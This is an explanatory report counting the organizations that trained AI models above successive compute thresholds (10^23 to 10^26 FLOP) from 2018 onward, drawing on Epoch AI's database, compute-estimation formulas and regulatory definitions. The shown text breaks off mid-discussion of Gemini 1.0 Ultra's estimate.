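# How many organizations have trained AI models above successive compute thresholds, 2018 to 2026

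## What the model databases record and how organizations are counted

Researchers usually measure the size of an AI model's training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They estimate this number for individual models and publish the estimates in databases. Most figures drawn from those databases count models. This report instead counts the organizations that have trained a model above a given size, and records when each first did so. The thresholds are 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

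By the start of 2018, only DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had trained a model with more than 10^23 operations. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, as the first above that threshold. By June 2025, probably at least twelve organizations had passed 10^25, a threshold a hundred times higher, based on a list of 33 models from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Above 10^26, the list had Elon Musk's company xAI and, on an estimate that Epoch AI labelled speculative, Anthropic. Later counts have less evidence behind them because the biggest developers now publish very little about how they train their models.

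### FLOP, training compute and thresholds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. (FLOPS, or FLOP/s, is a measure of chip speed.) A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, and an organization's first crossing is the date of its first model above that threshold.

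Numbers this large mean little without an example. Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, is a good one because Meta published so much about it. Meta ran about a thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips for 72 days. An A100 can do roughly 312 trillion operations a second at its theoretical best, and Epoch AI assumes that Meta got 40% of that. Multiplied out, this comes to nearly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the cost at $1.1 million in 2023 dollars, which covers electricity and a share of the price of the hardware. Scaling that one training run up and down gives a rough idea of each threshold:

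| Training compute | A100 chips and time needed | Cost at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,000 chips for 9 days | $140,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 chips for 93 days | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 chips for 93 days | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 chips for 93 days | $140 million |

These costs are probably underestimates. Rahman and colleagues, using December 2023 rental prices, estimated that training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave a cost of tens of millions of dollars for 10^25 FLOP and hundreds of millions for the most advanced models. The chip counts are too high for recent models, because newer chips do more operations per second than an A100.

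Three of the four thresholds have a use outside the databases. The lowest, 10^23, is roughly the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024). The European Commission's *General FAQ* also uses it as an indicative threshold for a "general-purpose" model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 is among the most capable and so carries systemic risk. The 10^26 threshold comes from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and reappears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026. The remaining threshold, 10^24, just fills the gap between 10^23 and 10^25.

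### Epoch AI's database

Nearly every public number on this subject traces back to one database. It held more than 3,700 models after its update of 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Each row lists a model's name, the organization that made it, country, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), training data size, chips and training time, with notes on the source of each figure.

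Of the 3,731 models listed, 98% have a named organization, but only 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute. The number of chips is given for 23% and the training time for 15%. If a developer gives no compute figure, Epoch AI's staff estimate one where they can and label how far off it might be: within a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 30 for "Speculative".

The date column, used to date first crossings, records when a model was published, announced or released. Training may have finished months earlier. Epoch AI's staff enter the 15th if they know only the month and 1 July if they know only the year, so a cluster of first crossings on 1 July would be an artefact.

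To enter the database, a model must have reliable documentation that it exists, include a component that learns, and have actually been trained. Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. In the original search for models above 10^23 FLOP, Rahman and colleagues checked benchmark leaderboards, looked on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for models with at least a billion parameters and 100 downloads, and read the first 100 results for AI keywords in fifteen languages besides English. Chinese searches on Baidu were among the most productive and found many large models that the team hadn't known about.

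The search for models above 10^25 FLOP was narrower. Epoch AI's staff reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough chips (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance), briefly checked other known developers, and then looked for models with high leaderboard scores or many downloads. This is a sensible way to find good models, but it is less likely to find an organization that used 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model and kept it off the leaderboards, and such an organization should also be counted.

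Three subsets of the database turn up constantly in other people's charts, and only one of them suits the question.

- **Notable models** (1,128 of the 3,731) advanced the state of the art, or had many citations, a million monthly users, historical importance or a high training cost. Size alone does not decide it, so a small but influential model qualifies. The criteria are also a little unsettled: Epoch AI's main data page sets the citation bar at 1,000, while Epoch AI's documentation has 5,000. The cost bar is a million dollars or 1% of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater, which means that it rises over time.
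- **Frontier models** (138) were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. In September 2025 the definition was still the top ten. A ranking like this can never show that the number of organizations at the top has grown much, because the number of places is fixed.
- **Large-scale models** are those above 10^23 FLOP. Here the bar stays put, which is what a count over time needs.

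Even the large-scale set includes uncertain cases. The database marks 521 models as "possibly" over 10^23, which covers both models with an estimate above that threshold and models that only appear large enough. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted the two groups separately and listed 81 confirmed models and 86 unconfirmed ones. A total for large-scale models is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the unconfirmed ones are included.

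### Where the other published counts come from

Our World in Data and Stanford University's AI Index both publish widely quoted charts of large or notable AI models, but their agreement with Epoch AI does not confirm Epoch AI's data. Two of Our World in Data's charts are based on that data, so they omit any model that Epoch AI misses. The metadata for *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) give the address of the source file, which is Epoch AI's own spreadsheet of large-scale models, downloaded on 19 August 2026. *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* carries the credit "Epoch AI (2026) – with major processing by Our World in Data".

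The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a copy of Epoch AI's notable models dataset from 12 February 2026. The AI Index states that the dataset is not a census. It also counts DeepMind's research under Google, while Epoch AI keeps the names separate. In its chart of organizations, OpenAI has the most notable models in 2025 (19), followed by Google (12) and Alibaba (11). An organization can appear on the chart without having trained a large model, so the number of organizations shown does not indicate how many have crossed a compute threshold.

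Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has also kept a list of large models, and Hugging Face hosts a huge catalogue of downloadable ones. Rahman and colleagues used both to find candidates for Epoch AI's list, so the three overlap, but someone could still check the other two for models that Epoch AI missed.

Regulators may eventually provide a better check, because they can require companies to disclose information that outsiders have to guess. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or once it becomes clear that it will. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so that record will take time to fill. California requires developers above 10^26 FLOP to publish a report with each new model, but the report does not have to include the compute figure. The FRONTIER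 Act would go furthest, with a public registry of large developers above 10^26 FLOP, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The registry would list organizations rather than models and leave out developers below certain levels of revenue and AI spending. The act is still a bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) page shows that it was introduced and sent to committee on 23 July 2026.

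### From models to organizations

In principle, the count for a compute threshold is the number of distinct organizations that trained at least one listed model above it. An organization first crosses the threshold on the date of its earliest such model.

In Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI has eight entries, Google DeepMind six and Anthropic five, for a total of 19. A rising number of models can therefore mean that more organizations are training at that scale, or just that the same few are releasing models more often.

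Counting the distinct entries in Epoch AI's organization column does not give an accurate number of organizations, because the column lists Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as three different names and puts all the names for a joint project in one cell. Filtering on the compute column also drops eight of the 33 models, which have no compute figure. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. All eight belong to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which have other models above the threshold, so the number of organizations is the same with or without them.

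Organizations can be counted in two ways. The cumulative count is the number that had crossed a threshold by a given date, which shows how many have demonstrated that they can do so. The active count is the number that released a model above the threshold during a given year, which shows how many are still doing so. For example, the start-up Inflection AI has two models on the 10^25 list, the later one from March 2024, so it belongs in the cumulative count for 2025 but not in the active count for that year.

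It is also not always clear whether published model counts are running totals or figures for a single year. For 2020, Rahman and colleagues give 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in one passage and two in another. Epoch AI, publishing six months later, gave a total of five by 2020. These figures seem to mix the two kinds of count, but they are hard to reconcile even so.

Four kinds of case need a rule.

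**Joint projects.** Microsoft and Nvidia built the language model Megatron-Turing NLG together in 2021. Rahman and colleagues add a joint model to the tally of every organization involved, which seems right for a count of who has taken part in training at a given scale. But it gives a junior partner full credit for a model it might not have managed to train alone. Under EU law, according to the law firm Freshfields, the legal provider of a consortium's model is typically the consortium's coordinator, so a count of EU providers would usually include one organization where Epoch AI counts two or more.

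**Mergers.** Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023. DeepMind and Google count as two organizations before that date and as one afterwards, and the merged organization keeps the earlier of their two first-crossing dates. Because both had the same owner all along, they could also be counted as one throughout, as the AI Index in effect does. The choice changes the early counts by one but doesn't affect the count at 10^25 FLOP, which neither laboratory had reached before the merger. xAI merged into SpaceX more recently. SpaceX had no model of its own on the 10^25 list, so the merged organization, which Epoch AI now calls SpaceXAI, takes over xAI's place and dates.

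Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often by a different company and usually with far less compute. The figure in Epoch AI's compute column includes the original training, so a small firm that adapts a giant model can appear to have trained one. Epoch AI leaves such versions out of its 10^25 list. An organization should count only if the compute it used itself exceeds the threshold. California's definition is similar. Fine-tuning adds to a model's total, but a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute. The European Commission is less strict and treats a company that modifies a model as a provider once it uses more than a third of the original compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, so a company that qualified by modifying that model would also exceed 10^25 with its own compute.

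**Unreleased models.** A model counts if its developer has announced it and finished training it, even if the public cannot use it. Epoch AI also included Llama 4 Behemoth on the 10^25 list while Meta was still training it, but Meta already counted because of Llama 3.1-405B. The EU's obligations apply to models on the EU market, which can include some that a company uses only internally to provide a service, while California's law covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. No public count includes secret models, and Rahman and colleagues say they do not know how many there are.

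### Five models, several counts

An invented example shows how much these rules matter. Suppose the models below are the only ones above 10^25 FLOP, and Aster buys Borel at the start of 2024.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Aster | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Released |
| Model 2 | Borel (coordinator) and Corvus | 2023 | 3 × 10^25 | Released |
| Model 3 | Dunmore, by fine-tuning Model 1 | 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25, of which Dunmore spent 0.1 × 10^25 | Released |
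| Model 4 | Elgin | 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Announced, never released |
| Model 5 | Aster | 2024 | 6 × 10^25 | Released |

Under the rules above, three organizations had crossed 10^25 by the end of 2024: Aster (which now includes Borel), Corvus and Elgin. The table names five, but Dunmore is excluded because it used only a tenth of the threshold itself. Counting Borel separately after the purchase would raise the total to four. Crediting joint projects only to the coordinator and excluding unreleased models would instead leave only Aster.

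The cumulative count was three at the end of both 2023 (Aster, Borel and Corvus) and 2024. Elgin crossed the threshold for the first time in 2024, but the purchase of Borel offset this by removing one organization from the count. Over the same period, the active count fell from three to two, while the number of new models rose from two to three, or stayed at two excluding Dunmore's.

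## 2018 to 2022: the first organizations above 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP

According to Epoch AI's records as of early 2025, nobody trained a model above 10^23 FLOP in 2018 or 2019. Google and OpenAI joined DeepMind above that threshold in 2020, and by the end of 2022 at least 17 organizations had crossed it, including a Russian search company and a Chinese university. The records also list seven organizations above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2022, but that count is less certain because the evidence is strong only for Google, reasonable for OpenAI, and weaker for the other five.

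Most developers in this period still published how many parameters their models had and how much text they trained them on. Readers can estimate training compute from those two numbers, so they can check many of the entries.

### The direct estimate

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the formula is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

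A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* page explains. In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running total, which takes 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4, because at each layer the computer must calculate both the adjustments to that layer's parameters and the error to pass back to the layer before. If the model goes through the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

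GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's own figure was 3.14 × 10^23. Google's language model PaLM, from April 2022, has 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens:

6 × (540 × 10^9) × (780 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Training compute depends on both parameters and training tokens, so parameter counts alone are a poor guide to it. DeepMind used about the same compute to train two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion.

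The formula also uses the number of tokens processed during training, which can differ a lot from the size of the dataset. OpenAI collected about 499 billion tokens for GPT-3 but trained it on 300 billion. Using the larger number would make the estimate two-thirds too high.

Some developers report about a third more compute than the formula gives because they count recomputation. To save memory, they discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. This adds 2 operations per parameter, which raises the formula's multiplier from 6 to 8. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, reported 3.54 × 10^23 FLOP for its language model Yuan 1.0, which has 246 billion parameters and was trained on 180 billion tokens. The formula gives that figure with a multiplier of 8, but 2.65 × 10^23 with a multiplier of 6. Meta's OPT-175B had as many parameters as GPT-3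 and was trained on as many tokens, yet Meta reported more compute, 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, probably for the same reason. Epoch AI uses the developer's own figure if there is one, so its database mixes the two conventions. The difference is too small to affect any known first crossing of 10^23, but it matters for one model near 10^24.

For sparse models, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the most common kind, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts". Google's GLaM, from December 2021, has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses just 96.6 billion for each token. With 600 billion training tokens, that comes to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's staff got a similar figure, 3.6 × 10^23, from the chip time that Google reported. Using all 1.2 trillion parameters would have given 4.3 × 10^24, which is twelve times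 too high and well over the next threshold.

If a developer publishes enough information for either method, Epoch AI prefers the direct estimate to one based on chips and training time, because the second usually requires guessing how fully the developer used the chips.

### First crossings of 10^23

DeepMind's two AlphaGo models, from October 2017, used more than ten times the compute of any earlier model, according to Rahman and colleagues. The original Transformer, a translation model from the same year whose design GPT-3 later used, took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the compute for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 also stayed below 10^23 FLOP. Google's chatbot Meena was the first language model to pass that threshold, in 2020, and GPT-3 followed later that year.

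The table below lists each organization's first model above 10^23 FLOP, up to the end of 2022. All entries except Meena come from Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*, as of March 2025.

| Organization | Country | Model | Date | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | UK | AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 3.4 × 10^23 |
| Google | US | Meena | 2020 | Over 10^23 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
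| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | US | Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Inspur | China | Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| LG | South Korea | EXAONE 1.0 | December 2021 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | China | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Meta | US | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
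| Yandex | Russia | YaLM | June 2022 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Hugging Face and BigScience | US and France | BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Amazon | US | AlexaTM 20B | August 2022 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Tsinghua University | China | GLM-130B | August 2022 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | Luminous-supreme | August 2022 | 3.5 × 10^23 |

Except for Meena, the table covers only models above about 1.7 × 10^23. An organization that barely crossed the threshold may therefore be missing, and some of those listed may have crossed it earlier with a smaller model. This makes the yearly counts minimums:

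| Year | Organizations that had crossed 10^23 by the end of the year | Organizations with a new model above 10^23 that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 10 | 9 |
| 2022 | 17 | 10 |

DeepMind and Google count separately here, as they had not yet merged.

The cumulative count rose by seven in 2022, but the active count rose by only one. Of the nine organizations active in 2021, only Google and DeepMind had another model above the threshold in 2022. The other seven (AI21 Labs, Microsoft, Nvidia, Inspur, LG, Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory) may have trained large models that year without publishing enough detail to estimate their compute. Even so, many organizations seem to have trained one model at this scale and then paused.

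Many of the newcomers were apparently trying to match GPT-3. Six of the models in the table, from seven organizations, were each trained with between 3.5 and 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just above GPT-3's total. Jurassic-1-Jumbo has 178 billion parameters, BLOOM has 176 billion, and OPT-175B has 175 billion, the same number as GPT-3. According to Rahman and colleagues, OPT-175B was the first model at this scale that the public could download.

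By 2022, organizations could match GPT-3's training compute without a giant cluster. BigScience, an international collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained BLOOM on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in 117 days. Tsinghua University used 768 A100s for two months. Amazon used only 128 for about four months, but its model, AlexaTM 20B, is one of the smallest in the table.

The count at 10^23 FLOP is fairly robust. Most of the estimates have Epoch AI's "Confident" label (within a factor of 3), and most are at least three times the threshold. AlexaTM 20B and YaLM have less room for error. YaLM has 100 billion parameters, so the direct estimate is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP if Yandex trained it on its 300 billion tokens once.

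Two other institutions would join the list if fine-tuning counted. McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, worked with Meta on the chatbot BlenderBot 3, which *Compute-intensive models* lists at 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Nearly all of that compute went into training OPT-175B, the Meta model that BlenderBot 3 was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2% of the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

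The number of models above 10^23 FLOP grew faster than the number of organizations training them. As of April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted two such models from 2020, 21 from 2022 and 42 from 2023. Of the 81 models in their full count, which includes the two AlphaGo models, 71 came from industry. Large developers account for much of the growth. Google released nine of the 2022 models in Epoch AI's table, three of them further-trained versions of PaLM.

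### Changes to the early record

Counts for past years can change. Rahman and colleagues found 21 models above 10^23 FLOP for 2022. About a year later, *Compute-intensive models* included at least 22 for that year, even though it left out those below 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's staff may have found more models, revised compute estimates for known ones, or changed which models they included.

The AlphaGo entries are harder to explain. Rahman and colleagues listed nothing between the two AlphaGo models in 2017 and Meena in 2020, but later charts drawn from the same database begin in 2019. The change seems to have come after March 2025, when both AlphaGo models were still in Epoch AI's table. Our World in Data's chart was still titled *Cumulative number of large-scale AI models by domain since 2017* in February 2025. There seems to be no public explanation for the change. A start in 2019 suggests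 that both AlphaGo models dropped out. It may also mean that a model from 2019 was added, unless the chart's axis simply begins a year early.

Both AlphaGo estimates were weak, and neither had a confidence label. The formula for language models doesn't work for a program that learns by playing against itself, so one of Epoch AI's calculations for AlphaGo Zero started from 29 million practice games, with 211 moves per game and 0.8 seconds per move, for a total of 4.9 billion seconds of play. Epoch AI's staff had even less information about AlphaGo Master and described their figure as a guess. AlphaGo Zero had reached AlphaGo Master's strength after 60 to 75% of its training, so they scaled AlphaGo Zero's compute down to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. AlphaGo Master's estimate therefore depends on AlphaGo Zero's, and cutting AlphaGo Zero's figure to less than a third would put both models below the threshold.

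Epoch AI's procedures allow for this kind of change. The *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, lets anyone who spots an error leave a comment, and staff then correct the figure or mark the entry "Wrong". Staff can also flag a model for exclusion from statistical analysis. A date column shows when someone last changed a row but not what they changed, so an outsider with only the current database cannot reconstruct an earlier count.

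Organization names also change. The guide cites merging "Google Research" into "Google" as an example of tidying up, but PaLM was still listed under "Google Research" in March 2025.

Removing the AlphaGo models would move DeepMind's first crossing from October 2017 to December 2021, when it published Gopher. The cumulative count would then be zero at the end of 2018 and two at the end of 2020, unless an organization with a 2019 model took DeepMind's place. The count from the end of 2021 onwards would not change.

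### First crossings of 10^24

At 10^24, small errors matter much more, because several estimates are only just above the line. These are the entries that decide the count up to the end of 2022:

| Organization | Model | Date | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Alternative estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | FLAN 137B | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
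| LG | EXAONE 1.0 | December 2021 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^23 |
| Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| Google | PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | None needed |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Unknown |

FLAN 137B almost certainly took less than 10^24 FLOP to train. Google made it by fine-tuning the base version of its chatbot LaMDA, and Epoch AI's staff calculated the compute from the 2.49 trillion tokens in LaMDA's dataset. But Google's own figure for training LaMDA was 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP, which means that the model was trained on only about 430 billion tokens. Epoch AI's staff didn't make this mistake with BIG-G, another Google model of that size, because they used the number of training steps to work out that it was trained on 681 billion of the 2.8 trillion tokens available.

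Whether Megatron-Turing NLG exceeded 10^24 FLOP depends on what counts as training compute. The model has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Multiplying the product of those two numbers by 6, the usual estimate, gives 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying by 8 instead gives 1.14 × 10^24, close to the figure in the database, so that figure probably includes recalculated forward passes. If they are excluded, the model falls just short of the threshold. Nvidia's first crossing then moves to June 2024, when it released Nemotron-4 340B, and Microsoft has no model above 10^24 in *Compute-intensive models*.

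LG's date is probably too early. When LG announced EXAONE in December 2021, it was still training the 300-billion-parameter version listed in the database. The largest version it had finished had 175 billion parameters. Epoch AI's estimate, which it labels "Speculative", also depends on a guess about how the model processed 250 million images. Under the same assumptions, the 175-billion-parameter version would have used 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the threshold.

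It is unclear whether ERNIE 3.0 Titan exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Baidu described its training text as 4 terabytes, mostly Chinese. Epoch AI's staff converted this to 668 billion tokens and assumed that the model read all of them once, which puts it 4% above the threshold. They used a conversion rate for English, but in the entry for Yuan 1.0 they assumed twice as many words per gigabyte of Chinese. Using the Chinese rate would raise the estimate. But Inspur had a 5-terabyte corpus and trained Yuan 1.0 on only 180 billion tokens of it. If Baidu used a similar share, ERNIE 3.0 Titan would be far below 10^24 FLOP. Baidu's paper suggests only that the model took more compute than GPT-3, so the "Confident" label seems too strong.

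PaLM is therefore the first model that clearly passed 10^24 FLOP. Google published its parameter and token counts, the chips used, the training time and how efficiently the chips were used. Its estimated training compute is 2.5 times the threshold.

OpenAI was probably second, with GPT-3.5, but it never published the model's size or training data. A Microsoft paper gave the size as 175 billion parameters, but its authors reportedly withdrew it because they did not know the size. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP "Speculative", so it could be wrong by a factor of 30. Inflection AI later grouped GPT-3.5 with models trained with no more compute than PaLM, which would make the estimate roughly an upper limit.

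## 2023: the first models above 10^25 FLOP and the end of disclosure

Three organizations first crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2023: OpenAI in March, Inflection AI in November and Google in December. Only Inflection AI published a figure for its training compute. The figures for the other two are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for OpenAI's GPT-4 depends heavily on a leak.

Neither OpenAI nor Google published the parameter and token counts needed to estimate training compute directly, so Epoch AI's staff had to estimate it from the chips used and the models' test scores. For one model from early 2024, they estimated it from the model's cost.

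### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI published GPT-3's size, training tokens and total compute in 2020. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives none of these figures and no details of the hardware, the makeup of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

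The GPT-4 Technical Report includes charts of performance against training compute, but OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and plotted the smaller models as fractions of it. OpenAI predicted one measure of GPT-4's performance from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Readers would need the compute of at least one model on the chart to convert those fractions into FLOP.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) nevertheless combined the charts with published scaling laws and arrived at about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. By the direct estimate, that would be almost 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 100 times Epoch AI's figure. The paper identifies no source for so much text and gives 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens as more realistic for a mixture-of-experts model. That comes to at most 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

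Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, rejected the safety explanation. They argued that OpenAI kept the design secret because others could copy it, which is close to the first of OpenAI's own two reasons. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic, Inflection AI and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon.

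### Who followed and who did not

Google cut back its disclosure the most sharply. In April 2022 it published enough to estimate PaLM's compute in two ways. In December 2023 it named the type of chip used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but Epoch AI had to guess the rest of the hardware setup. In early 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora came out with so little information that Rahman and colleagues left both off their main list. They ended their article by urging developers to report compute.

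Meta continued to publish training details for models such as Llama 2, as did the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi for Falcon-180B. Developers that let people download a model reveal little by stating its size, because anyone with the file can count the parameters. But these models used much less training compute than those whose details were secret. As of April 2024, Falcon-180B was the downloadable model with the most training compute, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. Of the downloadable models that Rahman and colleagues found above 10^23 FLOP, 86% were below 10^24. Information was therefore scarcest for the models that determine the count at 10^25 FLOP.

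### The hardware estimate

Researchers can instead estimate compute from the machines that did the training, as with Llama 2:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization

Multiplying the first and third terms gives the chip time. For example, 100 chips running for ten days use 1,000 chip-days. Developers sometimes publish only this total, which can replace the two terms in the calculation.

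Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed, but it depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, can do about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. Guessing the wrong format can double or halve an estimate. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and because equipment fails. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large training runs. SemiAnalysis put the upper limit for training language models on A100s at about 60%.

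Estimates of training compute can have a sizeable error even when the inputs are good. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives BLOOM's training as 1.16 million A100-hours at 150 trillion operations a second per GPU, or 48% of peak. These figures multiply to 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI's database lists 3.7 × 10^23. Part of the gap is probably recomputation, and the hours may include time lost to interruptions.

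### GPT-4

Only one of the four inputs for GPT-4 is official:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25,000 A100s | Leaked |
| Peak speed | 312 trillion FLOP per second | Nvidia's specifications |
| Training time | 90 to 100 days | Leaked |
| Utilization | 32 to 36% | Leaked |

The leaked values come from a July 2023 report by Patel and Wong, who said they had gathered their information from many sources. SemiAnalysis put the details behind a paywall, but they soon appeared on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). A repost titled *GPT-4 Tokens* includes all three values and attributes the low utilization partly to the many failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

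Epoch AI seems to rely on much the same information. *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 A100s for GPT-4, and Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, an Epoch AI article, still used 90 to 100 days. Taking 95 days and 33% utilization, both within the leaked ranges, gives Epoch AI's figure:

25,000 × (312 × 10^12) × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

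The leaked ranges for time and utilization allow anything from 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25. If the leak was wrong about either, the range is wider. The next table keeps the 25,000 chips and varies the other two inputs:

| Utilization | 60 days | 95 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
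| 50% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

Only the top left combination is below the threshold. At 33% utilization, OpenAI would have had to finish training in less than 45 days to stay under 10^25 FLOP.

The number of chips is also in doubt. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), also from SemiAnalysis, gives about 20,000 A100s, with the same 90 to 100 days and total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Those figures require utilization of 40 to 44%, so the two SemiAnalysis accounts cannot both be right. But even at 33% utilization, 20,000 chips running for 95 days would perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above 10^25.

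The other leaked details are consistent with the hardware estimate. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, that each token passed through two of them, and that OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens. These figures give a direct estimate of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, plus the compute for the parameters that all tokens share. The agreement doesn't confirm the hardware estimate, since both estimates come from the same leak.

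Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so its lower end is just below the threshold. If the estimate is about as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor, the interval implies a roughly 90% chance that GPT-4 passed 10^25. The interval is much narrower than the factor of 30 that goes with the entry's "Speculative" label. The label seems to reflect the quality of the sources, while the interval is based on the assumption that the leak was broadly right.

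### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Epoch AI's staff estimated Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure also labelled "Speculative". They combined a hardware estimate with benchmark imputation, which infers compute from a model's test scores. Epoch AI's database lists 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips, but its staff describe the inputs on the hardware setup as "guesstimates" in their notes.

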